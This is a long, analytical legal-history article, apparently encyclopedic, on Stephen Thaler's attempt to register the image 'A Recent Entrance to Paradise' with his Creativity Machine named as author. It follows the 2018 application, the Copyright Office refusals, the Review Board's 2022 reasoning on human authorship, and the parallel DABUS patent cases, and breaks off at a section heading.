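# Stephen Thaler's Creativity Machine copyright claim: from the 2018 application to Thaler v. Perlmutter

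## Copyright registration, Stephen Thaler and the Creativity Machine

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* is a US lawsuit about whether copyright can cover a picture that no human made. In November 2018 the inventor Stephen Thaler asked the United States Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, to register the picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his computer system, the Creativity Machine, as the author. The Office refused three times. Thaler sued the Office and its head, Shira Perlmutter, in 2022, and lost in the district court and again on appeal. By early March 2026 the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case, leaving him with no further appeal, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

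### What the Office registers

Section 102(a) of the US Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship" once someone has fixed them in a tangible form such as paper or a computer file. Congress deliberately left the phrase undefined, so its meaning comes mostly from the courts. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a dispute over listings copied from a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that a work is original if its author created it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. The alphabetical list of subscribers did not meet this standard. Almost any picture does, and the Office never refused Thaler's for lack of creativity. But the *Feist* test also requires an author, so a work cannot pass it unless somebody or something counts as its author.

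Copyright arises when a qualifying work is created. Registration officially records a claim to that copyright, and owners register for the legal benefits the Copyright Act provides. The owner of a US work ordinarily cannot sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered or refused the claim. Timely registration also makes the owner eligible for attorney's fees and statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. A certificate obtained within five years of publication is presumptive evidence in court that the copyright is valid.

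A copyright application has separate lines for the author and the claimant. The author is whoever created the work, and is the copyright's first owner. The claimant is whoever owns the copyright when the application is filed. If a novelist has sold all her rights to a publisher, she is the author and the publisher is the claimant. Another line, called the transfer statement, explains how the publisher got the copyright, in this case by written contract.

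The law sometimes treats a person who created nothing as the author. Under section 101 of the Act, a work is made for hire if an employee prepares it within the scope of the job. A specially ordered or commissioned work also qualifies, but only if it falls into one of nine listed categories, such as a translation, an atlas or part of a film, and both sides sign a document calling it a work made for hire. The employer or commissioning party is then the legal author from the start, even if it is a corporation. The doctrine appealed to Thaler, who invoked it in his application, because it showed that US law already has authors that are not human beings.

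The Office applies these rules through the Compendium, its manual of registration practice. Under the human authorship requirement in Section 306, the Office registers a work only if a human being created it. The Office derives this rule from two nineteenth-century Supreme Court decisions. *Trade-Mark Cases* (1879) tied copyright to "the fruits of intellectual labor", and *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884) extended it to photographs because they could embody an author's "original intellectual conceptions". Section 313.2 applies the rule to machines. Citing that section in its March 2020 letter to Thaler (reproduced in Brown Neri Smith & Khan's *Appellant's Appendix*), the Office said it would not register what a machine produces "randomly or automatically" unless a human author had contributed enough creativity to the result. The Compendium is not a statute, a point Thaler's lawyers would stress.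 The Office replied that its reading of the Act was longstanding and rested on court precedent.

### Thaler, Imagination Engines and Ryan Abbott

Thaler has a doctorate in physics. His biography in Urbasm's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a web post that he wrote himself, lists work on high-energy lasers and on stealth and nuclear technology. A neural network is a program of simple units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights until the inputs produce the right outputs. On Christmas Eve 1988, according to *IEI History* from his company, Imagination Engines, Thaler trained a neural network on Christmas carols and then destroyed it by simulating the death of its neurons. The resulting lyrics included "in the end all men go to good earth in an eternal silent night". He incorporated the company in Missouri in August 1997, the month of his first patent on the Creativity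 Machine, and it later worked for clients including the US Air Force.

According to the same company history, a Creativity Machine trained on hit melodies produced 11,000 musical hooks in 1995, which were "promptly copyrighted", and the company received a US copyright in June 2003 for a million machine-made English words. Neither entry includes the name listed as author. If both entries are accurate, Thaler's company had already claimed copyright in machine output before 2018, and the new element that year was the disclosure of machine authorship.

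Ryan Abbott, the lawyer who filed the application, had also written about disclosure. He is a law professor at the University of Surrey in England and practises with Brown Neri Smith & Khan in Los Angeles. *I Think, Therefore I Invent*, his 2016 law review article, argued that patent law should recognise computers as inventors. He later cited it to the Copyright Office as evidence that people had filed for intellectual property without revealing that a machine did the creative work. He also wrote a book chapter on protecting computer-generated works in the United Kingdom, where a 1988 statute gives such works copyright and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. The application was therefore a test case, brought by a lawyer who had already argued for recognising computers as inventors and an inventor who had been describing his software as creative for two decades.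 By 2022 the two had settled on the term "AI-generated work" for output that would normally qualify for copyright but to which no human contributed as an author in the traditional sense.

### How the machine works, according to Thaler

"Creativity Machine" is the name of a design that Thaler has built in many versions. The abstract of the original patent, reprinted in Imagination Engines' *IEI Patents*, describes a neural network trained in some field of knowledge, an apparatus that disturbs the network, and a second network that evaluates the output and selects from it. Thaler's follow-up patent, also called *Device for the autonomous generation of useful information*, explains the design in enough detail to check each step.

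In one of its examples, Thaler trains the first network on three tunes, "Twinkle, Twinkle Little Star", "Daisy" and "Mary Had a Little Lamb". The network has eight inputs, ten units in the middle and eight outputs. Two inputs carry the number of the song, four carry the position of the note, and two carry its pitch and duration. The outputs carry the same items for the next note. When its outputs are looped back as inputs, the undisturbed network plays whichever tune the song number selects.

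Thaler then applies random numbers to the network's inputs, which makes it jump from one tune to another, so that pieces of both end up side by side. Alternatively, he damages the network itself by setting some of its connection weights to zero or adding random amounts to them. He says this produces more than noise because the trained weights act as constraints. Light damage leaves most of them in place, so the outputs stay close to the training examples. Heavier damage relaxes more of them, and features of different examples begin to combine. Too much damage produces nonsense. Imagination Engines' *Machine Generated Art* describes a demonstration from the late 1990s in which a network trained on portraits produced new faces at a mean damage level of about 0.06 (the company does not define the scale) and gibberish well above it.

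The second network, which Thaler calls the alert associative center, is trained separately and scores the first network's output. In the music example, the system discards any note that scores below a threshold, restores the weights and removes a different random selection. The 1997 abstract describes both the link to this second network and a feedback connection to the first as optional. According to a summary on the Imagination Engines website, the feedback can raise the level of noise to get more novel results, or lower it so that the first network can learn the better ones.

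In the patent's other main example, the standard by which the second network scores comes from people. To design a coffee mug, Thaler proposes to show viewers mug profiles made of random stripes and have them rank the profiles for beauty and usefulness. Those rankings train both networks. The first learns to produce a shape from a rating, and the second learns to produce a rating from a shape. The machine can then generate mugs without human control, but it selects them by the taste of the people who did the ranking. This hardly gives those people authorship of a mug, but it shows that the word "autonomous", which Thaler uses constantly, describes only how the machine runs and not how it was prepared.

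There is little outside confirmation of these claims, and what exists is old. The basic effect is the best supported. In January 1995 the journal *Neural Networks* published Thaler's report on a simple network that, when deprived of meaningful input and randomly damaged, produced mostly its stored memories but also some patterns it had never stored. In an article for the magazine PC AI, he wrote that he knew of nobody else who had tried to get useful information from noise inside a network. Outsiders' opinions of the machine were divided. KDnuggets' *The Machine That Invents* (2004) reports the view of Robert Kozma, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, that the design was far more flexible than rule-based AI. *New Scientist* ran a cover story on the machine in the 1990s that, according to the company, ended with an AI expert comparing it to a perpetual motion machine. Gunn (1998),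 in *Can Artificial Intelligence Have a Near-Death Experience?*, examined Thaler's program from the perspective of literary criticism and concluded that its underlying theory could not support a complete simulation of human intelligence. A January 2004 *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* profile by Hesman, which was not a test of the machine, credited it with inventions including the Oral-B CrossAction toothbrush and quoted Thaler calling himself "the man behind the curtain".

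A patent does not prove that a device works, since examiners ordinarily judge it from its description and do not run it. Little evidence beyond the company's own statements supports the larger claims that the design far outperforms rival methods or that its later versions have feelings. The outside judgments all predate the picture by at least eight years.

### How the picture came about

*A Recent Entrance to Paradise* shows railway tracks running into a portal, amid what look like green and purple plants. Imagination Engines dates the image to 2012 and attributes it to DABUS ("Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience"), a system of thousands of neural networks that had by then processed thousands of photographs. The company writes that "out of pure curiosity" it allowed connections inside DABUS to be cut at random to simulate a dying brain. DABUS also generated the title.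 Thaler published the image on Urbasm in May 2016, in a numbered series that begins with visions of heaven and ends in hell, and presented the series as a simulated near-death experience.

The company's account of the mechanism also includes an image of a zone plate, a pattern of concentric rings. DABUS contained a network holding what the company calls false memories of pain or pleasure, and the zone plate served as a "hot button" among them. It set off a simulated surge of neurotransmitters, which strengthened the whole chain of networks then active, and the merged memories in that chain became the picture. The company concludes, "So, no human guided the formation of this image", but its next sentence explains that a human installed the false memories. Both statements can be true. Whether the second one matters depends on how much preparation the law counts as authorship, a question Thaler's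 US filings never raised with the Office.

Thaler disclosed more in India. Thyagarajan reports in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author* (November 2026) that Thaler applied to register the same picture there and told the Indian Copyright Office that he had trained the system on photographs he had taken himself, curated thesaurus entries and English sentences. In August 2026 the Registrar accepted that the picture was original, but found that Thaler had caused its creation because he designed the system and chose its training method and inputs. Indian law defines the author of a computer-generated work as the person who causes its creation. The US Act has no such clause, so the finding does not carry over, but an American examiner might still have wanted to weigh these facts about human involvement.

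The Indian application also named DABUS as the author, whereas the American one named the Creativity Machine. Imagination Engines sometimes calls DABUS an advanced form of Creativity Machine, but elsewhere describes it as a departure in many respects from the older pairing of a generating network with a critic. If so, the 1997 patent describes at most part of the software that made the picture.

None of this reached the Office. The administrative record, meaning the papers the Office had before it when it decided, runs to 37 pages: the application, a copy of the picture, three refusals and two requests for reconsideration. It does not explain how the machine works. The closest it comes, in the file that Brown Neri Smith & Khan compiled, is a note on the application that "a computer algorithm running on a machine" had created the picture autonomously, and a later statement that Thaler was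 the machine's owner, user and programmer. The record contains nothing on training data, the zone plate or the cutting of connections. The Office accepted Thaler's statement that the machine had worked alone and refused his application on that basis.

### The parallel campaign for DABUS patents

Thaler and Abbott were meanwhile trying the same idea in patent law. They sought patents on a drinks container with a fractal wall and a flashing light for attracting attention, naming DABUS as the sole inventor and Thaler as the owner. The Artificial Inventor Project, which presents their side of the campaign, counts filings in 18 jurisdictions. The US Patent and Trademark Office refused the application. A federal court in Virginia upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Hirshfeld* (2021), which the Copyright Office's Review Board used against the picture within months. The appeals court for patent cases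 affirmed the ruling in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). Intepat's *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India's DABUS Position* (2026) summarizes the appeals court as holding that an inventor under the Patent Act must be a natural person, whatever part an AI system played. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023. In December 2023 the UK Supreme Court read the British statute the same way. It also held that owning DABUS did not make Thaler the owner of its inventions, because the doctrine of accession, which gives the owner of a cow her calf, does not apply to intangible property. Verdict quoted Lord Kitchen's caution that the appeal did not concern whether inventions by autonomous machines should be patentable. Thaler's clearest win is a 2021 South African patent that lists DABUS as inventor, though the office that granted it does not examine the substance of applications.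 German and Swiss courts have let applications go forward, but with a human as the inventor, reasoning that it is enough to have caused the invention. The European Patent Office's Legal Board of Appeal rejected a similar attempt in February 2026. In March 2026 the project listed challenges as pending in Canada, China, Brazil, South Korea and New Zealand. India refused the application on April 15, and Thyagarajan's *Can AI be considered inventor under patent law?* reported that the Delhi High Court took up Thaler's appeal in July.

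## The 2018 application and the refusals of 2019 and 2020

Ryan Abbott signed the application for *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* on November 3, 2018. The routine entries include the title, completion in 2012, and first publication in the United States on May 25, 2016. The outcome of the case depended on the entries for the author and the owner.

Abbott listed "Creativity Machine" as the author. He described what it had created as "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine" and answered "Yes" when asked whether the picture was a work made for hire. An applicant must also give the author's nationality or domicile, so the form lists the machine as domiciled in the United States. The form names the claimant as "Steven Thaler", a misspelling that also appears in the Review Board's decision more than three years later, and gives "Ownership of the machine" as the transfer statement. In a separate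 note, Abbott told the Office that he wanted to register the picture "as a work-for-hire to the owner of the Creativity Machine".

These entries are inconsistent. If the picture was a work made for hire, Thaler's name belonged on the author line as the employer, and he needed no transfer statement. If the machine was the author, the copyright began with the machine, and Thaler had to acquire it. In the Compendium's chapter on examining applications, the U.S. Copyright Office (2021) gives examples of acceptable transfer statements, including "by written agreement" and "by court order". The examples do not include owning the author, and a machine cannot sign an agreement. Under the same chapter, an examiner should determine before registering a work whether the claimant appears to have the right to claim the copyright. An examiner could therefore have challenged Thaler's ownership without discussing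 whether a machine can be an author.

The form also carries a second date, May 19, 2019. Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the appeals court's opinion, gives it as the day Thaler applied. But its label on the form is "Registration Decision Date", while the application date and Abbott's certification are both November 3, 2018. The Review Board and the Office's index of the record also use the November date. It is unclear what happened on May 19, since the Office did not send its refusal until August. The legal argument does not depend on which date is right, but the November date means Thaler waited nine months for a first answer rather than three.

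### The choice of author

Thaler could have obtained a certificate most easily by naming his company as the author. His lawyers pointed out in their 2022 complaint that the U.S. Copyright Office does not require a company claiming a work made for hire to disclose which human made it. If Thaler had named his company, they wrote, the Office would have registered the picture and nobody would have known that it came from an AI. They are probably right that the examiner would have registered it, because the Office generally accepts the facts in an application unless something else in the file or its own records contradicts them, and it does not ordinarily investigate. But the Office also holds that a company's work needs a human who prepared it on the company's behalf. A certificate in the company's name would have depended on an employee who did not exist, unless Thaler was that employee, in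 which case the question of what he had contributed would remain.

He could also have named himself. If he had not mentioned the machine, an examiner would have had little reason to doubt him. If he had disclosed it and explained how he prepared it, the result is harder to guess, because the Office would have had to decide whether building, training and disturbing a neural network was enough. Millett wrote that the rule requires only a human author, the person who "created, operated, or used" the AI, which seems to favor such a claim. But she also noted that in 2023 the Office refused to register the AI-made images in a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, even though the applicant had named a human author. The Office would probably have refused Thaler too, but the refusal would have been about his own contribution, and a court reviewing it would have had to consider that contribution.

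Naming the machine as the author made refusal almost certain. Abbott had described the picture in nearly the same terms that the Compendium uses to exclude machine output. This approach made sense only for an applicant who was more interested in arguing the legal question than in registering the work.

### Whether the rule rewards concealment

Abbott argued against the rule in both of his requests for reconsideration. He wrote that the Office knew about the machine only because Thaler had disclosed it. Anyone else in control of a creative AI could name themselves as the author and get a registration, so in his view the rule encouraged applicants to act dishonestly. He argued that it also devalued the claims of people who had made something themselves.

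In a footnote to its February 2022 decision, the Review Board said it did not believe that following existing case law would lead applicants to commit fraud. It noted that knowingly making a false statement of a material fact in an application is a crime, and that the Register can cancel an invalid registration. "Applicants who mislead the Office do so at their peril," the Board wrote. Thaler's lawyers quoted that sentence in the complaint four months later. They replied that the Office does not test for AI-generated works and has no means of doing so, and that other applicants had very likely registered some already.

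Thaler's side has the stronger argument on the facts. The Office takes most statements on trust, and a penalty deters few people if nobody checks. The Board's answer is more convincing for works that make money, because the defendant in an infringement suit has a strong reason to find out where a picture came from. But the argument cannot show that a machine is an author. The Office would find it just as hard to catch someone who registers a friend's painting as their own, and that is no reason to change the rule on who counts as the author.

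The Office now requires applicants whose work contains more than a minimal amount of AI-generated material to disclose it and describe the human author's contribution, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It still relies on applicants to tell the truth. The Office has registered hundreds of works that include such material.

### The letter of August 12, 2019

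The Office's Visual Arts Division issued the first refusal in a letter signed "Examiner Angello". In the two sentences specific to Thaler's application, Angello wrote that the picture "lacks the human authorship necessary to support a copyright claim" and that, by the applicant's own account, a machine had created it autonomously. The rest of the letter covers the general test of originality and the two nineteenth-century precedents, and explains that beauty, commercial value and effort do not count. Angello did not discuss work made for hire or Thaler's claim to own the copyright.

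Angello also wrote that copyright protects "original works of human authorship", citing section 102(a) of the Act. The word "human" is not in that section. The Office bases the requirement on its reading of the cases, and the dispute was over whether the section should be read that way.

An applicant can ask the Office twice to reconsider a refusal. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reconsideration Procedure for Refusals to Register*, each request is due within three months of the refusal and must explain why the applicant thinks the Office was wrong. It can also include supplementary information. The sheet enclosed with Angello's letter listed fees of $250 for a first request and $500 for a second. By March 2020 the Office had raised them to $350 and $700. At the rates on the sheets Thaler received, his two requests would have cost $250 and $700, or $950 in total. A different examining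 attorney considers the first request afresh, according to the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's summary of the case, *Copyright Office Review Board Reaffirms that Human Authorship is a Prerequisite*.

### Abbott's first request

The first request is dated September 8, 2019 at the top and September 23 beside Abbott's signature. The Office stamped it on October 16. All three dates fall before the November deadline, so the request was on time whichever one is used.

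Abbott conceded that the picture "lacks traditional human authorship", because an AI had generated it autonomously. But he argued that the human authorship requirement was unconstitutional and had no support in statute or case law.

Much of the request is about incentives. The Constitution lets Congress grant copyright to promote progress, and copyright does this by allowing owners to charge for their works. Abbott accepted that an AI does not respond to money, but said that the people who develop and own one do. If its output could be copyrighted, the machine would be worth more to them, they would build more such machines, and the public would get more works. Abbott described this as rewarding effort "upstream from the stage of creative activity". He added that without copyright, a business might have to use a person for work that an AI did better, just to get something it could protect.

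Abbott's argument is weak where it assumes that developers need this reward, because he gave no evidence for it. Most of the evidence since then suggests they don't. The UK government notes that the United States and China both see more investment in AI than Britain does, although neither has special protection for works without a human author. OpenAI told the government that ending the British protection would not affect the company, which claims no copyright in what its systems produce. The comparison between countries is rough, since the American and Chinese economies are far larger, and some Chinese courts have protected AI-generated images where the user shaped the result. But it is hard to find a developer who was waiting for copyright before investing in AI. Millett added that under the American rule, people still have an incentive to create work with an AI's help, since they can be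 its authors.

Abbott also relied on moral rights, which include an author's right to credit for a work. He wrote that taking credit for a machine's picture would diminish the accomplishments of people who create without one, though it would not be unfair to the machine. Naming the machine would also let its developers take credit for what they had built. The worry about false credit is reasonable, and respondents to the British consultation broadly agreed that AI-generated content should carry a label. But a label would be enough to address that worry, and giving Thaler the exclusive right to copy the picture would not make its attribution more honest.

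Abbott accepted that a machine has no legal personality and cannot own property. He argued that the copyright should therefore go by default to the machine's owner, much as people may exploit other things they own. He cited corporate authorship of works made for hire as a precedent. If the Office preferred to give the copyright to the machine's user or programmer, Thaler would still receive it, because he was also the user and programmer.

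That was convenient for Thaler, but it hid a problem with commercial image generators, where the owner is usually a company, the programmers are its employees, and the user can be anyone with an account. Abbott's default would give the company the copyright in its customers' pictures, even if the company didn't want it. The British rule, which he cited as support, would usually favor the customer.

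### The British rule on computer-generated works

Abbott cited the United Kingdom to show that a legal system could protect works without human authors. The *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, which he misdated to 1998, protects such works for 50 years from creation. Abbott named Ireland, India and New Zealand as countries that had followed the United Kingdom, and Hong Kong and Singapore have similar provisions.

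The British example supports less of Abbott's case than he suggested. It shows only that a legislature can allow copyright in a work without a human creator. Parliament created the British protection by statute, whereas Abbott was asking an agency to find it in an Act with no such clause. Section 9(3) also treats the person who arranged for the work's creation as the author, so an application on the British model would have named Thaler as the author instead of the machine.

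In March 2026 the UK government proposed removing the rule in the absence of evidence of its ongoing value. It had found little sign that anyone used the protection, and 78% of the people who answered this part of its online survey opposed keeping it, though many of the responses came from the creative industries. The government also pointed out an apparent contradiction: section 9(3) covers only original works, but British courts now test originality by asking whether a work reflects its author's own creative choices. It is hard to see how a work with no human author could pass that test.

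The rule was still law in 2026. Artquest's *Copyright and AI progress* reports that the government has deferred removing it while it monitors how people use the protection, and the official online text of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* lists no outstanding changes to section 9. In an October 13 letter to the responsible minister, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), the committee chair Caroline Dinenage complained that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take on AI and copyright more generally.

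### The charge about "Gilded Age" cases

Abbott wrote that the Office was relying on "non-binding judicial opinions from the Gilded Age" to decide a question about AI. He meant the *Trade-Mark Cases* and *Burrow-Giles*, and he called their remarks about the mind and intellect dicta, meaning comments that a court did not need to make to decide the case. He argued that AI did not exist in any meaningful sense at the time, and that the cameras of the day could not automate human creativity. He knew of no American statute that expressly required a human author. Courts had read the constitutional word "writings" flexibly, and he wanted "authors" read the same way.

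Abbott was right that neither case decided anything about AI, but that only left the question open. Apart from work made for hire, his request contains almost no analysis of the current Copyright Act, and it does not consider what the Act's other provisions imply about who can be an author. This was a serious gap. When the appeals court ruled in 2025, Millett relied mainly on those provisions, including the ones on an author's lifespan, heirs, signature and domicile, and on how the Office had understood the word "author" before Congress passed the Act, so the age of the Supreme Court cases mattered much less.

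### The refusal of March 30, 2020 and the second request

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, registration staff have four months to respond to a first request. Frank Muller, an attorney-advisor at the Office, took about five and a half. The delay did not help Thaler, because a missed deadline does not lead to registration.

In a short letter, Muller repeated that the Office registers only works created by human beings. He answered the point about corporate authors by adding that this includes a person who prepares a work made for hire on behalf of an organization. He then wrote that Abbott had provided "no evidence on sufficient creative input or intervention by a human author".

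Muller's word "sufficient" made the test stricter than the Compendium's. The Review Board and Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman both quote section 313.2 as excluding what a machine produces "without any creative input or intervention from a human author". Read literally, that exclusion would not apply if Thaler had made even a small contribution to the picture, while under Muller's wording he would have had to show more. Evidence of what he had done was relevant under either version.

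Abbott had until the end of June to supply some. He could include new information with a second request, and the regulation required him to address the reasons Muller had given. The available material included the installed false memories and Thaler's own training photographs.

The second request, dated May 27, 2020, contains none of this. Abbott updated the opening, added "AI-generated works" as another name for computer-generated works, and asked the Office to "list" the AI as an author rather than "acknowledge" it as one, as he had before. The rest is almost word for word the same, including the mistakes. He still misdated the British statute to 1998 and *Burrow-Giles* to 1886, two years late, and still described a Patent and Trademark Office consultation from August 2019 as "recently launched". His only response to Muller's sentence about evidence was to confirm again that the picture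 lacked traditional human authorship.

Abbott's decision not to send evidence of Thaler's role makes little sense as an attempt to get the picture registered, but it has a certain logic as a test of the human authorship requirement. Because Thaler claimed no human contribution, the Office could not refuse him for contributing too little, and there were no facts to dispute. The Review Board accepted his account and treated the requirement's validity as the only issue, which is also how a court would receive the case. If Abbott had sent the evidence, the Office might conceivably have agreed to register the picture with Thaler as its author, which would have ended the test. Abbott did not explain the decision in either request, so this is only a guess at his reasons.

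Abbott could have asked the Office to register the picture in Thaler's name if it would not accept the machine's, since lawyers routinely argue in the alternative. He came close in both requests when he wrote that Thaler was the machine's user and programmer, but he offered this only as a reason for Thaler to own the copyright. When Thaler later tried to rely on his own role in court, the judges would not consider it. The filings also gave the Office no reason to say how much a person must contribute to be the author of a picture made with AI, which is presumably what most people who make such pictures want to know.

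## The Review Board's decision of February 2022

The Review Board answered Abbott's second request on February 14, 2022, more than twenty months after he signed it. Three officials signed the seven-page letter: Perlmutter as Register, the Office's general counsel Suzanne Wilson, and Kimberley Isbell, its deputy director of policy and international affairs. It was the first time the Office had defended the human authorship requirement to Thaler at length. The letter was also the Office's final decision, so his only remaining option was to sue.

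The Board accepted Thaler's statement that no person had contributed, so he had two ways to win. He could produce evidence that a person was the author, or he could persuade the Board to "depart from a century of copyright jurisprudence". The file contained no such evidence, so the remaining question was whether the precedents required a human author.

### The phrase Congress left undefined

According to the House report on the 1976 Copyright Act, Congress left "original works of authorship" undefined to keep the standard of originality that courts had developed under the 1909 Act. The Board therefore treated the missing definition as an instruction to follow the older cases. Thaler's lawyers, Brown Neri Smith & Khan, drew the opposite conclusion in their June 2022 complaint, pointing out that the 1976 Act nowhere limits authorship to natural persons. The Board's reading fits the history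 better, but it makes the phrase only as restrictive as the older cases. The Board cited no case from the years of the 1909 Act in which a machine had made the work.

The Board used the same House report against Abbott's claim that the requirement was unconstitutional. The 1909 Act covered "all the writings of an author", and people were unsure whether this included everything the Constitution allowed Congress to protect. In 1976 Congress deliberately chose narrower words and left some material for future Congresses to add. The Board reasoned that Congress does not have to protect everything the Constitution allows, and that an agency cannot depart from the statute just because a different one might promote more progress. It cited *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), in which the Supreme Court said that such choices are generally for Congress. This fully answers Abbott's argument, because the Constitution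 gives Congress the power to grant copyright but does not require Congress to use it whenever there is a good reason to.

In a footnote, the Board added that the Supreme Court had suggested the Constitution itself requires a human author. If it does, Congress could not use its copyright power to adopt a rule like Britain's. The Board did not develop the point, which was unnecessary to its decision.

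### The Supreme Court cases

The Board quoted the *Trade-Mark Cases* as limiting copyright to works "founded in the creative powers of the [human] mind". The brackets show that "human" is an addition, so the quotation is not dishonest, but the dispute was about whether the mind had to be human. Angello and Muller had quoted the same phrase without the added word, and so did the Board in a footnote on the next page. The 1879 case was about whether Congress could protect trademarks under its power over authors' writings, so the justices had no reason to consider nonhuman minds.

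Thaler's lawyers replied that "mind" is too vague a test for machines. They cited Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, who in 1950 set aside the question of whether machines can think and asked instead whether a person could tell a machine's answers from a human's. They argued that copyright should likewise ask whether a machine's work is indistinguishable from a person's. But copyright already treats indistinguishable works differently depending on where they came from, which a reader cannot learn from the text alone. If two poets independently write the same poem, each can own a copyright in it, while someone who copies the poem gets none.

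*Burrow-Giles* is the strongest Supreme Court case the Board cites. A company that had copied a photograph argued that photographs have no author because they only reproduce what is in front of the lens. The Court disagreed and defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin". The Board also stressed the Court's references to humans, such as its description of copyright as the right of "a man" to what his own genius produces. This wording is weak evidence, since a judge in 1884 would have written "man" without meaning to exclude machines.

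In the complaint, Thaler's lawyers cited *Burrow-Giles* as an example of courts adapting copyright to new technology, and asked for the same treatment. They were right that the Court did not let the novelty of cameras decide the case. But the Court protected the photograph because it found that a person had conceived the image, and Thaler had told the Office that no person had conceived his picture.

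The two later cases add less. The Board cited *Mazer v. Stein* (1954) for the statement that a work must be "the author's tangible expression of his ideas". It also cited *Goldstein v. California* (1973), where the Court wrote that an author may be seen as an individual who writes a composition, but that in the constitutional sense the word means an "originator". That sentence arguably helps Thaler, because the Court was moving from a narrow meaning to a wider one. Thaler's lawyers quoted the same page of *Goldstein*, where the Court said that it had not read "Writings" and "Authors" in "their narrow literal sense". Nothing in the case suggests that an originator can be a machine, but it is an odd case to cite for a strict reading.

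The complaint also cited a 1975 case, *Twentieth Century Music v. Aiken*, in which the Supreme Court said that it must read the Copyright Act in light of its basic purpose when technology makes the literal terms ambiguous. The Court held that a restaurant playing the radio was not performing the songs. That ruling limited what copyright owners could control and did not address who can be an author.

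The Board said that Supreme Court precedent "makes human authorship an essential element of copyright protection". This overstates the four cases. In each, the Court took a human author for granted and did not have to decide whether copyright could protect a work without one.

Abbott argued in the second request that it is "not at all clear" that people and machines create by different mechanisms, and that certainly no functional difference justifies different rules. Because copyright exists to get new works made, he wrote, it should not matter what makes them. The Board cited Nadia Banteka's 2021 article *Artificially Intelligent Persons*, on when courts treat something as a legal person. She noted a trend toward requiring that the entity consist of people who are legal persons themselves, as a corporation does. Her finding supports the Board if an author must be able to hold rights. It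 does not establish that "author" means a human being, and Abbott had already conceded that a machine cannot own anything.

### Spirits, a monkey, a garden and jellyfish

The Board also relied on four appeals court decisions about things that people had not made, or had not made alone. In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), the court considered a book whose words supposedly came from spiritual beings. The Board quoted the court's statement that "some element of human creativity" was necessary for copyright.

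Thaler's lawyers replied that the book was protected. They also quoted the court's remark that the copyright laws "do not expressly require 'human' authorship" and that the status of machine-made works was controversial. The complaint adds "[AI-Generated Works]" in brackets to this quotation. The remark weakens the Board's case because it shows that the court knew about the question of machines and left it open. But the result does not help Thaler. The court protected the book because people had selected and arranged the revelations, and Thaler had not claimed to have done anything comparable.

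*Naruto v. Slater* (2018) began when a macaque in Indonesia took pictures of itself with a photographer's camera. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals sued the photographer on the monkey's behalf. The Board said the case held that a monkey cannot register a copyright. Thaler's lawyers correctly pointed out that the case was about who may sue. The court dismissed the claim because the Copyright Act does not let animals bring one. The lawyers added that this limit did not apply to Thaler, a human being suing over his own property.

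This corrects the Board's description but does not undermine most of its argument. The court had reasoned from the Act's references to an author's children, grandchildren, widow and widower, which it said "all imply humanity", and a machine has none of these either. The appeals court in Thaler's case later relied on the same kind of evidence from the Act. The lawyers also argued that human beings are animals, so a literal ban on animals suing would stop people from suing too. This is a weak answer because it was clear what the court meant by "animals".

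The complaint does not mention the other two cases. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the court rejected an artist's copyright claim in a wildflower garden because authorship is "an entirely human endeavor" and the garden owed most of its form to nature. This precedent is harder for Thaler than the monkey case because it was about what copyright can cover. It also shows that a person can plan something and still not be its author if other forces determine too much of the result. *Satava v. Lowry* (2003) is much weaker support because nobody disputed that the work had a human author. The court held that a sculptor of glass jellyfish could not stop others from depicting what nature had expressed first.

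The Board acknowledged that it knew of no US court that had considered whether AI could be an author. The closest ruling it could find was *Thaler v. Hirshfeld*, a patent decision from September 2021. So although the "century of copyright jurisprudence" consistently required a human author, courts had not yet applied that requirement to a machine.

### What the agencies had said

The Register's annual report for fiscal 1965 is better evidence than most of the court cases because it addressed computers directly. The Register wrote that the "crucial question" was whether a work was basically human, with the computer "merely being an assisting instrument", or whether a machine had conceived and executed the traditional elements of authorship. The Board said the Register had concluded from this that human authorship was required. The quoted passage is more tentative, saying only what the crucial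 question "appears to be". But it shows that the Office was already considering machine-made works a decade before Congress passed the current Act. Thaler's complaint does not respond to it.

Congress later set up the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU), partly to study works made with automatic systems. In its 1978 report, CONTU recommended no change to the law on such works and said that copyright depends on "at least minimal human creative effort at the time the work is produced", whatever device someone uses to make it.

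Thaler's lawyers replied that CONTU had considered autonomous creation by machines too speculative to address. If so, the commission was advising on computers as tools, and the Board should not have treated its advice as a considered answer to Thaler's question. Still, CONTU stated its condition in general terms, and a work with no human contribution does not meet it. The words "at the time the work is produced" could also weaken a claim based on preparing the machine beforehand, as Thaler had done with his training photographs and installed memories.

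The Board then turned to the Office's own manual, the Compendium. The 1984 edition said that a work "must owe its origin to a human being", and excluded material produced solely by nature, plants or animals. The version in force in 2022 gave more examples, including a photograph taken by a monkey, a song whose applicant names the Holy Spirit as author, automated translations, X-rays and machine-made patterns in linoleum. The Board conceded that no section explicitly addressed AI. Thaler's lawyers called the human-authorship requirement a "policy", and the Office can hardly prove that its reading of the law is right by quoting its own manual. But the 1984 edition does contradict the complaint's other claim, that the requirement was "novel".

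Finally, the Board cited a 2020 report in which the Patent and Trademark Office summarized public views on AI. The "vast majority" of commenters had said that existing law does not allow a non-human author and that this should not change. The Board agreed. The report is the weakest legal authority in the letter, since commenters do not decide what a statute means.

Thaler's replies show that the Board overstated what its precedents established, but they supply no precedent in his favor, and the Board noted that he had cited none. His best argument was that the question was open, while the Board's was that everything Congress had to work from in 1976 pointed toward a human author, even if no court had needed to rule that one was required.

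### Why the picture was not a work made for hire

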